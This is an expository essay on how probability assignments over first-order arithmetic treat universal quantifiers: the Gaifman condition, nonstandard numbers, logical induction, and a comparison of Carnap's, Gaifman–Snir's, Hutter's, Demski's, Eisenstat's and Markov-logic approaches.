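Under a coherent probability assignment, the probability that the first n instances of P(x) are all true never rises as n grows and never falls below the probability of ∀x P(x). It therefore has a limit, which is at least the probability of ∀x P(x). The Gaifman condition requires the two to be equal. Equivalently, it requires the probability of ∃x P(x) to equal the limit of the probability that at least one of the first n instances is true.

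### Certain instances, uncertain claim

Let P(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0=1 from the axioms of PA", so that U is "PA is consistent", and assume that PA is consistent. PA proves each of P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on by a finite calculation, so the limit probability of every C_n is 1. But PA does not prove U, so by non-dogmatism the limit probability of U is below 1. If it is 0.8, for example, the two sides of Gaifman's equation differ by 0.2.

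Garrabrant and colleagues give another example, a program called prg that takes longer and longer to run but outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. Suppose that PA can't prove the universal statement "for every x, prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2". PA still proves "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" for each n, because running the program on n supplies a proof. As n grows, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to the nth of these statements on day n approaches 1, but its probability for the universal statement converges to a value below 1.

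### Where does the missing probability go?

Since U implies C_n, coherence gives

Pr(C_n) − Pr(U) = Pr(C_n and not U).

The right-hand side is the total probability of the completions in which U is false but its first n instances are true. As n grows, this set of completions shrinks to those that contain "not U" together with every instance P(0), P(1), P(2), and so on. The missing probability equals their total probability.

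A complete, consistent theory can contain every instance P(n) and the negation of the universal claim. In the first example, PA together with "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, and it proves every P(n) because PA does. It also proves the negation of the universal claim, so any completion of it is a theory of this kind.

The compactness theorem shows that this can happen even when PA does not settle the instances. Add a new predicate R to the language, with no axioms about which numbers have it, and read R(n) as "raven number n is black". Now consider the infinite list

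"not every x has R", R(0), R(1), R(2), …

Any finite part of the list is true in the standard model if the first raven that isn't black has a large enough number. PA and the whole list therefore share a model, as in the earlier construction of a nonstandard model. Some element of that model lacks R, and it cannot be an ordinary number, so it is nonstandard. No instance refers to it, because the numerals name only the ordinary numbers.

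*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) describes an extreme case in which every instance has probability 1 and the universal claim has probability 0. All the probability is on one structure, which contains the ordinary numbers and a second row of elements that goes on forever in both directions. "The next number after" moves one place along whichever row an element is in. The example leaves out addition and multiplication, which would require a more complicated structure. The universal claim is that a predicate holds of everything, but in this structure it fails for one element of the second row.

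The Gaifman condition resembles countable additivity, the usual rule for adding up the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events, but it requires more. Hutter and colleagues point out that, by compactness, any coherent probability on sentences already corresponds to a countably additive distribution over structures. The Gaifman condition also requires this distribution to give probability only to structures in which every false universal claim has a counterexample that the language can name.

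Mercier and colleagues prove that coherence relative to structures in which every object has a name implies the Gaifman condition. In such structures, "some x has P" is true exactly when at least one of P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on is true, so the condition follows from countable additivity. Perhaps the condition seems harmless because people who picture only 0, 1, 2 and so on have already assumed it.

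### What the gap does to learning from examples

The gap also limits how much a reasoner can learn by observing instances. By Bayes' theorem, Pr(U | C_n) = Pr(U) / Pr(C_n). Hutter and colleagues note that this ratio approaches 1 exactly when Pr(U) is above zero and Pr(C_n) converges to Pr(U).

For example, suppose that the ravens are numbered and that R holds of x when raven x is black. One observer gives 50% to "every x has R" and 50% to a fair coin deciding the colour of each raven. A second observer also gives 50% to the coin, but gives 40% to "every x has R" and 10% to the possibility that R holds of every ordinary number and fails only for a nonstandard one. Both assign probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 2⁻ⁿ to the first n ravens all being black.

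| Black ravens seen, with no exceptions | Probability of U, first observer | Probability of U, second observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.533 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.776 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.799 |
| limit | 1 | 0.8 |

Both observers quickly rule out the coin, but the second can never rule out the nonstandard exception, because no observed raven is evidence for or against it.

A logical inductor over PA resembles the second observer. A program can list the sentences "C_n and not U" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and compactness shows that they are jointly consistent with PA. By uniform non-dogmatism, there is a single number ε > 0 such that each of them has a limit probability of at least ε. The limit probability of C_n therefore stays at least ε above that of U, which gives

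P_∞(U | C_n) ≤ P_∞(U) / (P_∞(U) + ε) < 1

for every n. The theorem doesn't tell us how large ε is, so the ceiling could be 0.999 or 0.3.

In the limit, conditioning on the instances of a claim such as "PA is consistent" doesn't change the claim's probability, because each instance already has probability 1.

### Closing the gap makes every arithmetical probability 0 or 1

One might try to repair this by adding the Gaifman condition to the rules of coherence. Mercier and colleagues prove that over PA this leaves no room for uncertainty about arithmetic. Every sentence of arithmetic that is true in the standard model must have probability 1, and every false one must have probability 0. (Their printed theorem has a product in the additivity rule, where it needs the sum of the two probabilities.)

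The proof starts with the simplest sentences and adds quantifiers one at a time:

1. Take a sentence that a finite calculation settles, such as "7 is prime". PA proves it if it is true and refutes it if it is false, so coherence alone gives it probability 1 or 0.
2. Now take ∃x ψ(x), where we have already shown that each ψ(k) has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If ∃x ψ(x) is true, then some ψ(k) is true and has probability 1. Since ψ(k) implies ∃x ψ(x), that sentence has probability 1 too.
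3. If ∃x ψ(x) is false, every ψ(k) has probability 0. The probability of "ψ(0) or ψ(1) or … or ψ(n)" is at most the sum of these zeros, so it is 0 for every n. By the Gaifman condition, ∃x ψ(x) also has probability 0.
4. A sentence ∀x ψ(x) is equivalent to the negation of ∃x ¬ψ(x). Its probability is 1 minus the probability of ∃x ¬ψ(x), which we know from steps 2 and 3.
5. PA proves that every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one in which all the unrestricted quantifiers come first. Repeating steps 2 to 4 therefore covers every sentence.

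Only step 3 uses the Gaifman condition. Mercier and colleagues begin with the Σ1 sentences and settle them using the fact that PA proves every true one, but that argument does not cover false Σ1 sentences. For example, "PA is inconsistent" is a false Σ1 sentence that PA does not refute, so its probability is 0 only because of step 3.

To see how strong the Gaifman condition is, let T be "for every n there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2". If T is true, PA proves each instance by exhibiting a pair, and the condition gives T probability 1. If there are only finitely many such pairs, then for some n the sentence "there is a pair above n" is false. Step 3 gives that sentence probability 0, and T implies it, so T also has probability 0. A reasoner who satisfied the condition would therefore have to know from the start whether T is true.

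No formula of arithmetic can define such a probability. If a formula gave Pr(φ) to any desired accuracy, then arithmetic could also express "for every n, Pr(φ) is within 2⁻ⁿ of 1", which would hold of exactly the true sentences. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula holds of exactly the true sentences, because one could use such a formula to construct a sentence that is true exactly when the formula does not hold of it.

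A probability that satisfies the Gaifman condition over PA is much harder to compute than the limit of a logical inductor. The latter is limit-computable, so an oracle for the halting problem is enough to calculate it to any accuracy. That oracle is not enough for a probability that satisfies the Gaifman condition over PA, and neither is a second oracle that solves the halting problem for machines equipped with the first, nor any oracle reached by repeating this step a fixed number of times.

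Some alternatives to logical induction can make the probability of a universal claim approach 1 as its instances accumulate, despite a claim to the contrary in online discussion. The assignment that gives every truth of arithmetic 1 and every falsehood 0 is coherent and satisfies the Gaifman condition, although no program can approximate it. By the theorem, it is the only such assignment for the plain language of arithmetic. Adding a predicate such as R allows many others, because the theorem fixes the probabilities of only the purely arithmetical sentences, and the first observer's uncertainty about ravens is compatible with the condition. Hutter and colleagues also prove that suitable probabilities exist for a much richer logic.

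### Asking only for the Π1 sentences

The full condition may be too strong. We could require only that the probability of every true Π1 sentence approach 1, since Goldbach's conjecture and "PA is consistent" are both Π1. Garrabrant and colleagues include this weaker version in their list of properties one might want in a reasoner.

A simple program can converge to the truth about every Π1 sentence by giving each one probability 1 until it finds a counterexample, and 0 afterwards. The difficulty is assigning other sentences probabilities that are coherent with these. Garrabrant and colleagues state that no computable method can converge to the truth about every Π1 sentence if its limiting probabilities are fully coherent.

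Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that even much weaker assumptions force a computable method to give some short, true Π2 sentences arbitrarily low limit probabilities. They assume that the method's probabilities for true Π1 sentences converge to 1 and that the method has "some plausible coherence properties". A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y that passes this check". Examples are T and "this program halts on every input". Their result came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New report* (2014) gives the abstract.

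We can see how such an error arises from a sentence about the method's own probabilities. Suppose that a program calculates P_n(φ), that these values converge for every φ, and that the limit is 1 for every true Π1 sentence. We need only one fragment of coherence: if a sentence has limit probability 1, any sentence that provably contradicts it has limit probability 0. Let σ be the sentence

"for every m ≥ 1 there is a day n > m on which P_n(σ) < 1/m".

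Gödel's method of self-reference turns this into a sentence of arithmetic. It is Π2 because a program can check the probability on any single day. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that σ is false. Then there is some m for which P_n(σ) is at least 1/m on every day after m, so the limit probability of σ is at least 1/m.
2. In that case, "P_n(σ) ≥ 1/m on every day n > m" is a true Π1 sentence, so its limit probability is 1. It contradicts σ, so the limit probability of σ is 0.
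3. These two conclusions are incompatible, so σ is true.
4. Since σ is true, for every m there is a day after m on which its probability is below 1/m. The probabilities converge, so their limit must be 0.

The method ends up giving probability 0 to the true sentence σ. If PA proves nothing false, it does not refute σ, so the method also violates non-dogmatism. This matches Garrabrant and colleagues' summary of Sawin and Demski's result that a computable method cannot both be non-dogmatic and learn all true Π1 sentences, even if its limit is only very weakly coherent.

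The outcome is different if we write σ about the prices of a logical inductor over PA instead. Again assume that PA proves nothing false. If σ were true, its price would go to 0. Non-dogmatism allows that only if PA refutes σ, but PA refutes no true sentence. So σ is false, and from some day m on its price stays at or above 1/m. "The price of σ is at least 1/m on every day after m" is then a true Π1 sentence. Its price cannot approach 1, because this sentence implies that σ is false, and coherence would then push the price of σ to 0.

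The logical inductor therefore remains unsure about a true sentence forever, while the other method becomes certain of a false one, "not σ". Both are mistakes, but the first seems less serious to me in most uses of a probability, because a bet at odds of a million to one is still safer than a bet at infinite odds.

### Is it a mistake to leave room for nonstandard numbers?

Hutter and colleagues regard learning universal claims from examples as one of the basic functions of a probability on sentences. They prove that a probability allows this learning for every universal claim of the relevant kind only if it satisfies the Gaifman condition. In their view, a reasoner who has seen every instance succeed and still doubts the universal claim has failed to learn it.

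Mercier and colleagues explain why the condition is attractive, though they eventually abandon it. A universal sentence is about all individuals, so if the individuals form a list, "all swans are white" means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. Once every item on the list has turned out white, there seems to be nothing left to doubt. They also give a practical argument for people who think there may be objects outside the list. An inductive logic only has to help us with things we will come across, and nobody will come across objects outside the list.

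This is a good argument for arithmetic. When mathematicians ask whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, they mean the numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on. A counterexample with infinitely many predecessors would interest them only as a fact about the axioms.

Garrabrant and colleagues defend leaving a universal claim uncertain even when every instance is certain, because the prover gives the market no basis for excluding nonstandard numbers. This uncertainty also lets us condition a logical inductor on "PA is inconsistent". Under the Gaifman condition that sentence has probability 0, so conditioning on it would require dividing by zero.

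The disagreement is really over which sentences describe a possibility. Hutter and colleagues have a small example that makes this clear. Suppose that a language has only one name, a, and one predicate, p, and consider the sentence

"a has p, and something lacks p".

The sentence "a has p, and there is something that lacks p" is true in a structure with two objects, where a names one that has p, and the other has no name and lacks p. The sentence is therefore consistent, so if every consistent sentence should have positive probability, this one should too. But under the Gaifman condition, a "there is" sentence can have positive probability only if at least one of its named instances does. Since a is the only name, the only instance is "a has p and a lacks p", which is a contradiction, so the sentence must have probability 0.

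Hutter and colleagues therefore keep the Gaifman condition and weaken non-dogmatism. They require a positive probability only for sentences that are true in some structure where names are enough to tell things apart. Garrabrant and colleagues keep non-dogmatism for every sentence that the theory does not refute, and lose the Gaifman condition.

Gaifman's side seems right about what we mean by "every number", but no computable method can apply that meaning consistently. A logical inductor's remaining uncertainty is still a drawback for someone who cares only about the ordinary numbers. If Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA, and therefore true, its price in a market over PA never approaches $1. A mathematician could prove the conjecture by proving its independence in a stronger theory, which suggests looking for a better prover.

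### Can a different prover close the gap?

The most direct way to close the gap is to use stronger axioms. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so in a market with a prover for ZFC, the price of "PA is consistent" goes to $1. However, if ZFC is consistent, it proves every instance of "ZFC is consistent" but not the sentence itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the same is true of any consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list.

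We cannot solve this problem by taking all the true Π1 sentences as axioms, because no program can list them. If one could, we could decide whether any given program halts by running it while watching the list for the sentence "this program never halts". Either the program would halt or the sentence would appear. With an oracle that supplied the list, we could prove every true Π1 sentence, but the enlarged theory would still not prove some true Π2 sentences, even though PA proves each of their instances.

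Stronger axioms also bring more risk. If ZFC were inconsistent, the trading test would not constrain the prices of a market over ZFC. Keeping the prover for PA and conditioning the market on the extra axioms reduces this risk, because the original prices remain available.

A reflection principle is a more systematic way to choose new axioms. The post *AI reflection problem* discusses the schema "if φ is provable, then φ", which expresses a system's general trust in its own proofs. When φ is "0=1", this amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. A stronger version, called uniform reflection, is aimed directly at universal claims:

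if, for every x, PA proves P(x), then, for every x, P(x).

Let P(x) again be "x does not encode a proof of 0=1". PA can prove that it proves every instance of P(x). If x does not encode such a proof, PA can prove P(x) by direct calculation. If x does encode one, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including P(x). Uniform reflection then gives "for every x, P(x)", which expresses the consistency of PA.

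But PA cannot prove this principle in general. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already proves. We have to add reflection as new axioms, and the enlarged theory then lacks reflection for its own proofs. We can add that too, and keep going. As long as a program can list all the resulting axioms, Gödel's theorem still applies and some true universal sentences remain unprovable.

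Alan Turing showed in 1939 that if the process continues through infinitely many stages, each true Π1 sentence can be proved under some description of the series of extensions. But the right description depends on the sentence, and we have no general method for choosing it without already knowing which sentences are true.

Reflection also helps only when a theory can prove that it proves every instance. In the prg example, PA might prove "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" for each ordinary number n but be unable to prove that it does so for every n. Uniform reflection for PA would then not apply.

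*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes a different reflection principle, one for probabilities instead of proofs. It allows a probability assignment to describe its own values without conflicting with Tarski's theorem. The paper shows that a suitable assignment exists but gives no way to compute it. Since the principle deals with statements about probabilities, it does not by itself connect a universal claim to its instances.

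The last remedy is to add the missing inference, the omega rule, to the prover. This rule lets us infer "for every x, P(x)" from the infinitely many premises P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. PA with this rule can prove every true sentence of arithmetic, and the argument for this is much the same as for the theorem of Mercier and colleagues. A calculation proves the simplest truths, one example proves a true "there is" sentence, and the omega rule proves a true "for every" sentence once we have all its instances.

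No sentence of arithmetic would then be independent, so non-dogmatism would no longer conflict with the Gaifman condition. But a prover publishes only finitely many sentences a day, so it can never finish collecting the premises, and no program can list the truths of arithmetic in some other way. If an oracle listed them, the market's algorithm could still set prices, and they would converge to 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods. However, the prices would no longer be computable, and conditioning this market on "PA is inconsistent" would not give a meaningful answer.

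Finite versions of the rule fail for other reasons. A prover that published a universal claim after a billion successful checks would publish the false claim that li(x) never falls below the number of primes up to x. It could not withdraw that claim, so once it also published a refutation, no world would be consistent with everything it had published.

A more careful prover could accept a program that prints a proof of P(n) for each n in place of the infinite list. The prover would still need to know that the program succeeds for every n, which is a Π2 claim. If PA proves that claim, uniform reflection already gives us "for every x, P(x)". Otherwise, the prover would be accepting one unproved universal claim to establish another.

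## How do other ways of assigning probabilities to first-order sentences treat quantifiers?

A logical inductor learns the meaning of "every" from its prover. Most other methods build that meaning into the probabilities themselves, often by fixing in advance which objects exist. Some of these methods are much better at learning laws from examples, but those are usually uncomputable.

### Multiplying over the instances

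In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap tried to derive probabilities from the structure of a language. For a language with one predicate, such as "is black", his preferred method gives Laplace's rule that if the first n ravens are all black, the next one is black with probability (n+1)/(n+2).

Let U be "every raven is black" and C_n "the first n ravens are black". Multiplying the successive probabilities gives

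Pr(C_n) = 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1).

U implies C_n, so Pr(U) ≤ 1/(n+1). If there are infinitely many ravens, this holds for every n, and Pr(U) has to be 0.

Observation doesn't help. After n black ravens, the next m are all black with probability (n+1)/(n+m+1). Someone who has seen 999 black ravens and no others would therefore give these probabilities:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
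| The next raven is black | 0.999 |
| The next thousand are black | 0.5 |
| The next million are black | 0.001 |
| All the rest are black | 0 |

Carnap accepted this. He argued that an engineer who relies on a law of physics to build a bridge needs the law to hold only for that bridge and perhaps a few others. That is reasonable for bridges, but it doesn't help a mathematician who wants to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true of every even number.

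Hutter and colleagues consider a cruder rule that makes the problem worse. A reasoner using it treats each raven's colour as a separate toss of a fair coin. However many black ravens it has seen, it gives the next one a probability of 1/2 of being black and remains certain that a raven of another colour exists.

The obvious repair is to give the law some probability of its own. If we put half the probability on U and spread the other half by Laplace's rule, then

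Pr(U | C_n) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/(n+1)) = (n+1)/(n+2),

which is about 0.92 after ten black ravens and approaches 1. But this repairs only one law. Hutter and colleagues find no simple rule for sharing out probability among quantifier-free sentences that would let every universal claim learn from its instances. They conclude that the quantified sentences have to be part of the construction from the start.

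One approach uses Jaakko Hintikka's normal forms, which describe a world by the kinds of things it contains. With the single predicate "is black" there are three descriptions: only black things exist, only non-black things exist, or both kinds exist. "Everything is black" is the first description, so its prior probability is 1/3 if the three are equally likely. With five predicates there are 32 kinds of thing and about 4.3 billion descriptions, and nested quantifiers make the number far larger. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) assigns probabilities to such descriptions and reports that the memory needed grows faster than exponentially with the depth of nesting. It also gives up full coherence by allowing logically equivalent statements to have different probabilities.

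### Fixing the objects in advance

Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982) extends the language of arithmetic with empirical symbols, such as a predicate R for "raven number x is black". Carnap had briefly raised the idea of starting from the language of arithmetic, according to Mercier and colleagues. In every structure Gaifman and Snir allow, the objects are the natural numbers and the arithmetical symbols have their usual meaning. The structures differ only in how they interpret the empirical symbols, for example in which numbers satisfy R.

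"Every" then means "every ordinary number", and the probabilities satisfy the Gaifman condition. As a result, the probabilities of quantifier-free empirical sentences, such as "R(1) and not R(2)", determine all the others. Consider the claim that infinitely many ravens are black:

∀x ∃y (y > x ∧ R(y)).

Suppose that each raven's colour is a fair coin toss.

1. Fix a value of x, say 5. At least one of the next n ravens is black with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.
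2. As n grows, this approaches 1, so "there is a black raven after number 5" has probability 1.
3. The same is true for every other x. Any finite number of these sentences are therefore all true together with probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition so is the whole claim.

Each quantifier becomes a limit, and a sentence with several quantifiers needs a limit of limits. A program can calculate the probabilities in step 1 exactly, but in general it cannot calculate the limits.

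Any probability over PA that meets the Gaifman condition assigns 1 or 0 to every purely arithmetical sentence, and no formula of arithmetic can define the whole assignment. Gaifman and Snir knew this, and proposed to call a probability definable if arithmetic can define its values on just the quantifier-free empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that this removes the reason for including arithmetic, because those sentences contain hardly any arithmetic.

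Their objection comes from two demands Hilary Putnam made of inductive logic, that the language be rich enough for science and that the probabilities be accessible to someone trying to use them. Mercier and colleagues also consider a compromise that allows only sentences up to a fixed level of quantifier complexity. Suitable probabilities are then definable in arithmetic, but they are computable only if every quantifier has a bound, as in "every number below 1,000".

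Fixing the objects doesn't solve Carnap's problem of universal claims getting probability 0 either. In Gaifman and Snir's framework, "every raven is black" still has probability 0 if Laplace's rule is used for R. Observing instances can establish a universal claim only if its probability starts above 0.

Hutter and colleagues also construct probabilities that meet this requirement. They work in higher-order logic, in which variables can stand for properties and functions as well as objects. Their system defines "for every" using equality, so "every x has P" abbreviates the equation stating that P is the property that holds of everything. The Gaifman condition becomes a condition on such equations. It requires the probability that two functions are equal to be the limit of the probability that they agree on longer and longer lists of named arguments.

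The construction itself is short:

1. List all the sentences that are true in at least one structure where names are enough to tell things apart.
2. For the ith sentence on the list, choose one such structure and give it the weight 1/(i(i+1)). The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, and they add up to 1.
3. The probability of any sentence is the total weight of the chosen structures in which it is true.

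If "every raven is black" is third on the list, it starts with a probability of at least 1/12. Suppose we inspect the ravens in order and they are all black. Any chosen structure in which the law is false contains a named raven of another colour, so we discard it when we reach that raven. The total weight of the remaining structures in which the law is false shrinks towards zero, while the weight of those in which it is true stays the same, so the law's probability approaches 1.

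This result depends on the language's vocabulary. The structure described earlier has the ordinary numbers, a second row of elements and a property that fails for just one element of the second row. If the language contains an operator meaning "the one thing that…", then "the one thing that lacks the property" names that element. The names 0, 1, 2 and so on then no longer cover every element the language can name, and checking ordinary numbers no longer pushes the probability of the universal claim to 1. Hutter and colleagues know of no way to keep the operator and avoid this problem, so they leave it out of their logic.

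No program can carry out the first step of the construction, because it would have to determine which sentences have a suitable structure. Hutter and colleagues also describe a tree that takes one sentence at a time and divides each branch's probability between the sentence and its negation. Whenever a branch includes the negation of "for every x, P(x)", the next step adds a counterexample with an existing name and gives it all of that branch's probability. Building the tree requires the same undecidable test. They call approximation an open problem, but for a probability over PA, the theorem in the previous section rules out even a method that converges in the limit.

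### Keeping the list of objects finite

The difficulties so far come from infinite domains. Markov logic networks, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006, avoid them by allowing only finitely many objects. With three ravens a, b and c, "every raven is black" becomes "R(a) and R(b) and R(c)", and "some raven is black" becomes "R(a) or R(b) or R(c)". Truth tables are then enough to evaluate these sentences, without a prover that handles quantifiers. *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (2019) says that most research on learning logical theories also uses finite domains, and so is "essentially propositional".

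A network consists of formulas with numerical weights. Its probability for a world is

Pr(world) = (1/Z) · exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …),

where w_i is the weight of formula i, n_i is the number of its instances that are true in that world, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Breaking a rule therefore makes a world less likely without making it impossible, which is useful for rules with exceptions.

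If the only formula is R(x) with weight 2, each raven is black with probability e²/(1 + e²), or about 0.88, independently of the others. The probability that all the ravens are black is then 0.28 for ten ravens and 0.000003 for a hundred. The probabilities multiply, as in Carnap's product, because the weight applies to each instance separately. Expressing a strict law requires either an infinite weight or a weight on the whole conjunction.

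The probabilities are coherent for the chosen list of objects, and in principle a program can compute them by summing over all the worlds. But ten people and the relation "x knows y" already give 100 atomic sentences and about 10³⁰ worlds, so in practice users rely on approximations.

A Markov logic network quantifies over a finite list of objects, so checking every object on the list settles a universal claim. But restricting the claim to a finite list changes its meaning. "For every number there is a larger one" is true of the natural numbers but false in any finite list of them. Peano arithmetic has no finite models, so a Markov logic network can represent Goldbach's conjecture up to a million but not the conjecture itself.

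### Drawing a theory at random

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) relies on the rules of first-order proof to handle quantifiers, without specifying which objects they range over. Its method draws random sentences one after another, with shorter sentences more likely, and discards any sentence that contradicts those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the resulting infinite list.

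Suppose, to keep things small, that the method draws only from four equally likely sentences: U, "not U", P(3) and "not P(3)", where U is "for every x, P(x)". The first draw has these effects:

| First draw | Chance that U ends up on the list |
|---|---|
| U | 1 |
| not U | 0 |
| P(3) | 1/2 |
| not P(3) | 0 |

The average is 3/8. The last row is 0 because "every" includes 3, so U contradicts "not P(3)". The same calculation gives P(3) a probability of 5/8, so the universal claim is less likely than its instance, as coherence requires.

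Demski proves that the full method is coherent. A theorem never contradicts a consistent list, so the method is certain to draw it eventually and keep it. The method never adds a refutable sentence to the list. For any other sentence, it eventually adds either the sentence or its negation, which then excludes the other.

No program can run this process exactly, since it would have to recognise every contradiction at once. Demski approximates it by repeated sampling:

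1. Draw sentences to build up a list. After each draw, search for a contradiction for a time t, and drop the new sentence if the search finds one.
2. Stop on drawing either the sentence of interest or its negation, and count the result as a yes or a no.
3. Increase t and start again with an empty list.

The proportion of yes results converges to the true probability, because any given contradiction takes only a finite time to find. Early samples can easily contain both "every raven is black" and "raven 3 is not black". A theorem with a very long proof looks like an open question for a while. Demski expects its probability to rise as the search confirms more of its instances, though he says making this precise requires further assumptions.

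He also concedes that the instances never push a universal claim all the way to 1. A single sentence is enough to show why. Let Q be a predicate that has no other use, and let E be

"0 has Q; if x has Q, so does the next number after x; everything with Q has P; and something lacks P".

E is consistent because it is true in a structure that contains the ordinary numbers, which have both properties, and one further object that has neither. The method therefore has some fixed chance ε of drawing E first. If it does, it will eventually add every instance P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on to the list, but never U. The probability that U is false therefore stays at least ε, however many instances we condition on.

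Demski's method also draws each sentence without regard to patterns among the earlier ones. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a modification, which Benja Fallenstein and Demski helped to develop, that samples Turing machines instead of sentences. One machine can print an infinite family of sentences, so a single draw can introduce a whole pattern.

### Conditioning on theorems as they arrive

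Another option is to start with a computable probability distribution that respects only truth tables, and update it by Bayes' theorem on each sentence a prover publishes. This is closer to logical induction, since the quantifiers again get their meaning from the prover. However, the order in which the prover publishes sentences can badly distort the probabilities.

Let U be Goldbach's conjecture, and suppose that a reasoner starts by treating U and each of its instances as separate coin tosses. The prover outputs ten axioms of the form "if U, then this instance". Each one removes half of the remaining worlds in which U is true and none of those in which U is false. After ten axioms, the probability of U has fallen from 1/2 to 1/1,025, although the reasoner has learned nothing that should count against Goldbach. If the prover then outputs the ten instances, the probability returns to exactly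 1/2, so the successful checks leave U no more likely than it was at the start.

*All Mathematicians are Trollable*, a post by Demski, shows that a cleverer starting point doesn't solve this. Take any computable probability that respects truth tables and gives no theorem of PA probability 0, and any sentence x that it puts strictly between 0 and 1. By choosing which theorems to publish, someone can then drive the probability of x as close to 0 or 1 as they like without publishing anything false. The post credits this proof mainly to Scott Garrabrant:

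1. Some theorem t has Pr(t | x) ≤ 1/2. If there were no such t, then given x, every theorem would be above 1/2 and every refutable sentence below it. A program could use this to separate the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences, which is impossible.
2. Since t is a theorem, "x → t" is a theorem too. Publish it.
3. This removes the worlds in which x is true and t is false, so at least half of x's probability disappears. The worlds in which x is false all survive. The odds on x therefore fall by at least half.
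4. Repeat as often as desired. To raise the probability of x instead, do the same with "not x".

If the instances are provable, the axioms in the Goldbach example have the form "x → t". A prover that only states what "every" means can therefore mislead such a reasoner by accident.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's solution to this problem. His method draws random sentences as Demski's does, but discards a sentence only if a truth table shows that it contradicts the earlier ones, which a program can check. The nth draw represents the nth sentence that the prover publishes. When the prover publishes φ on day n, the reasoner conditions on "the nth draw was φ" instead of just on φ.

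In the small example with four sentences, truth tables don't connect U with P(3), so each starts at 1/2. Now suppose the prover publishes "U → P(3)", a fifth sentence rare enough to ignore until then, which supplies the first-order logic that the draws were missing. Every later draw must be consistent with it, so the probabilities of U and P(3) become 3/8 and 5/8, the same as in Demski's version.

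Nobody can push the probability of an unsettled sentence x arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, because there is always a fixed chance that the next draw will be x and a fixed chance that it will be "not x". The probabilities also converge, and their limits depend on which sentences the prover eventually publishes, not on the order in which it publishes them. If these sentences include all logical truths, the limits are coherent.

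Like a logical inductor, Eisenstat's reasoner stays unsure of "PA is consistent" even after becoming certain of every instance. Its probabilities agree with truth tables every day, while a logical inductor's market prices may not always do so. But *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* calls the solution "a bit cheaty". The reasoner assumes that the published sentences come from one fixed distribution, so it never learns to expect more sentences of a kind that has been appearing regularly. A logical inductor does learn this, because a trader would otherwise exploit it.

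### Choosing a method

| Method | What "every" covers | Are the probabilities coherent? | Can a program compute them? | Do instances settle the universal claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnap's rule | an infinite list of individuals | yes | yes, for quantifier-free sentences | no, the law stays at 0 |
| Gaifman and Snir | the ordinary numbers | yes | at best for quantifier-free empirical sentences | yes, if the claim starts above 0 |
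| Hutter and colleagues | everything that has a name | yes | no | yes, if names can tell things apart |
| Markov logic networks | a finite list of objects | yes, for that list | yes, but slowly | yes, after checking the whole list |
| Demski | whatever first-order proof allows | yes | only in the limit | no |
| Eisenstat's method | whatever the published theorems require | for truth tables every day, fully in the limit | yes, each day | no |
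| Logical induction | whatever the published theorems require | only in the limit | yes, each day | no |

A Markov logic network is the natural choice for data about a known set of people, products or documents. It fits the aims that *Unifying Logic and Probability* (Russell, 2014) gives for combining logic and probability in classical artificial intelligence, which are to handle uncertainty and to learn from real data. Carnap's rule is even simpler, and it is good enough for predicting the next case when a general law isn't needed.

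Gaifman and Snir's framework suits questions about what an ideal observer could learn from endless observations, taking the mathematics as settled. Hutter and colleagues provide a standard for judging practical systems meant to learn laws, though no program can meet it exactly. Demski's method is more useful for studying how a reasoner might choose between whole theories, because one can at least simulate it.

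None of these five methods gives a mathematician a sensible probability for Goldbach's conjecture today. Gaifman and Snir's method assigns it 0 or 1, with no indication of which, and a Markov logic network is designed for a different problem. Demski's sampling procedure can produce a number at any time if we condition it on suitable axioms, but nothing ensures that its early estimates anticipate later proofs. Eisenstat's method is worth considering if the proofs might arrive in a misleading order and the reasoner has to update by Bayes' theorem. Logical induction is the only method in the table guaranteed to learn the patterns in its prover's output, and is the best choice for predicting the results of a proof search before they arrive.
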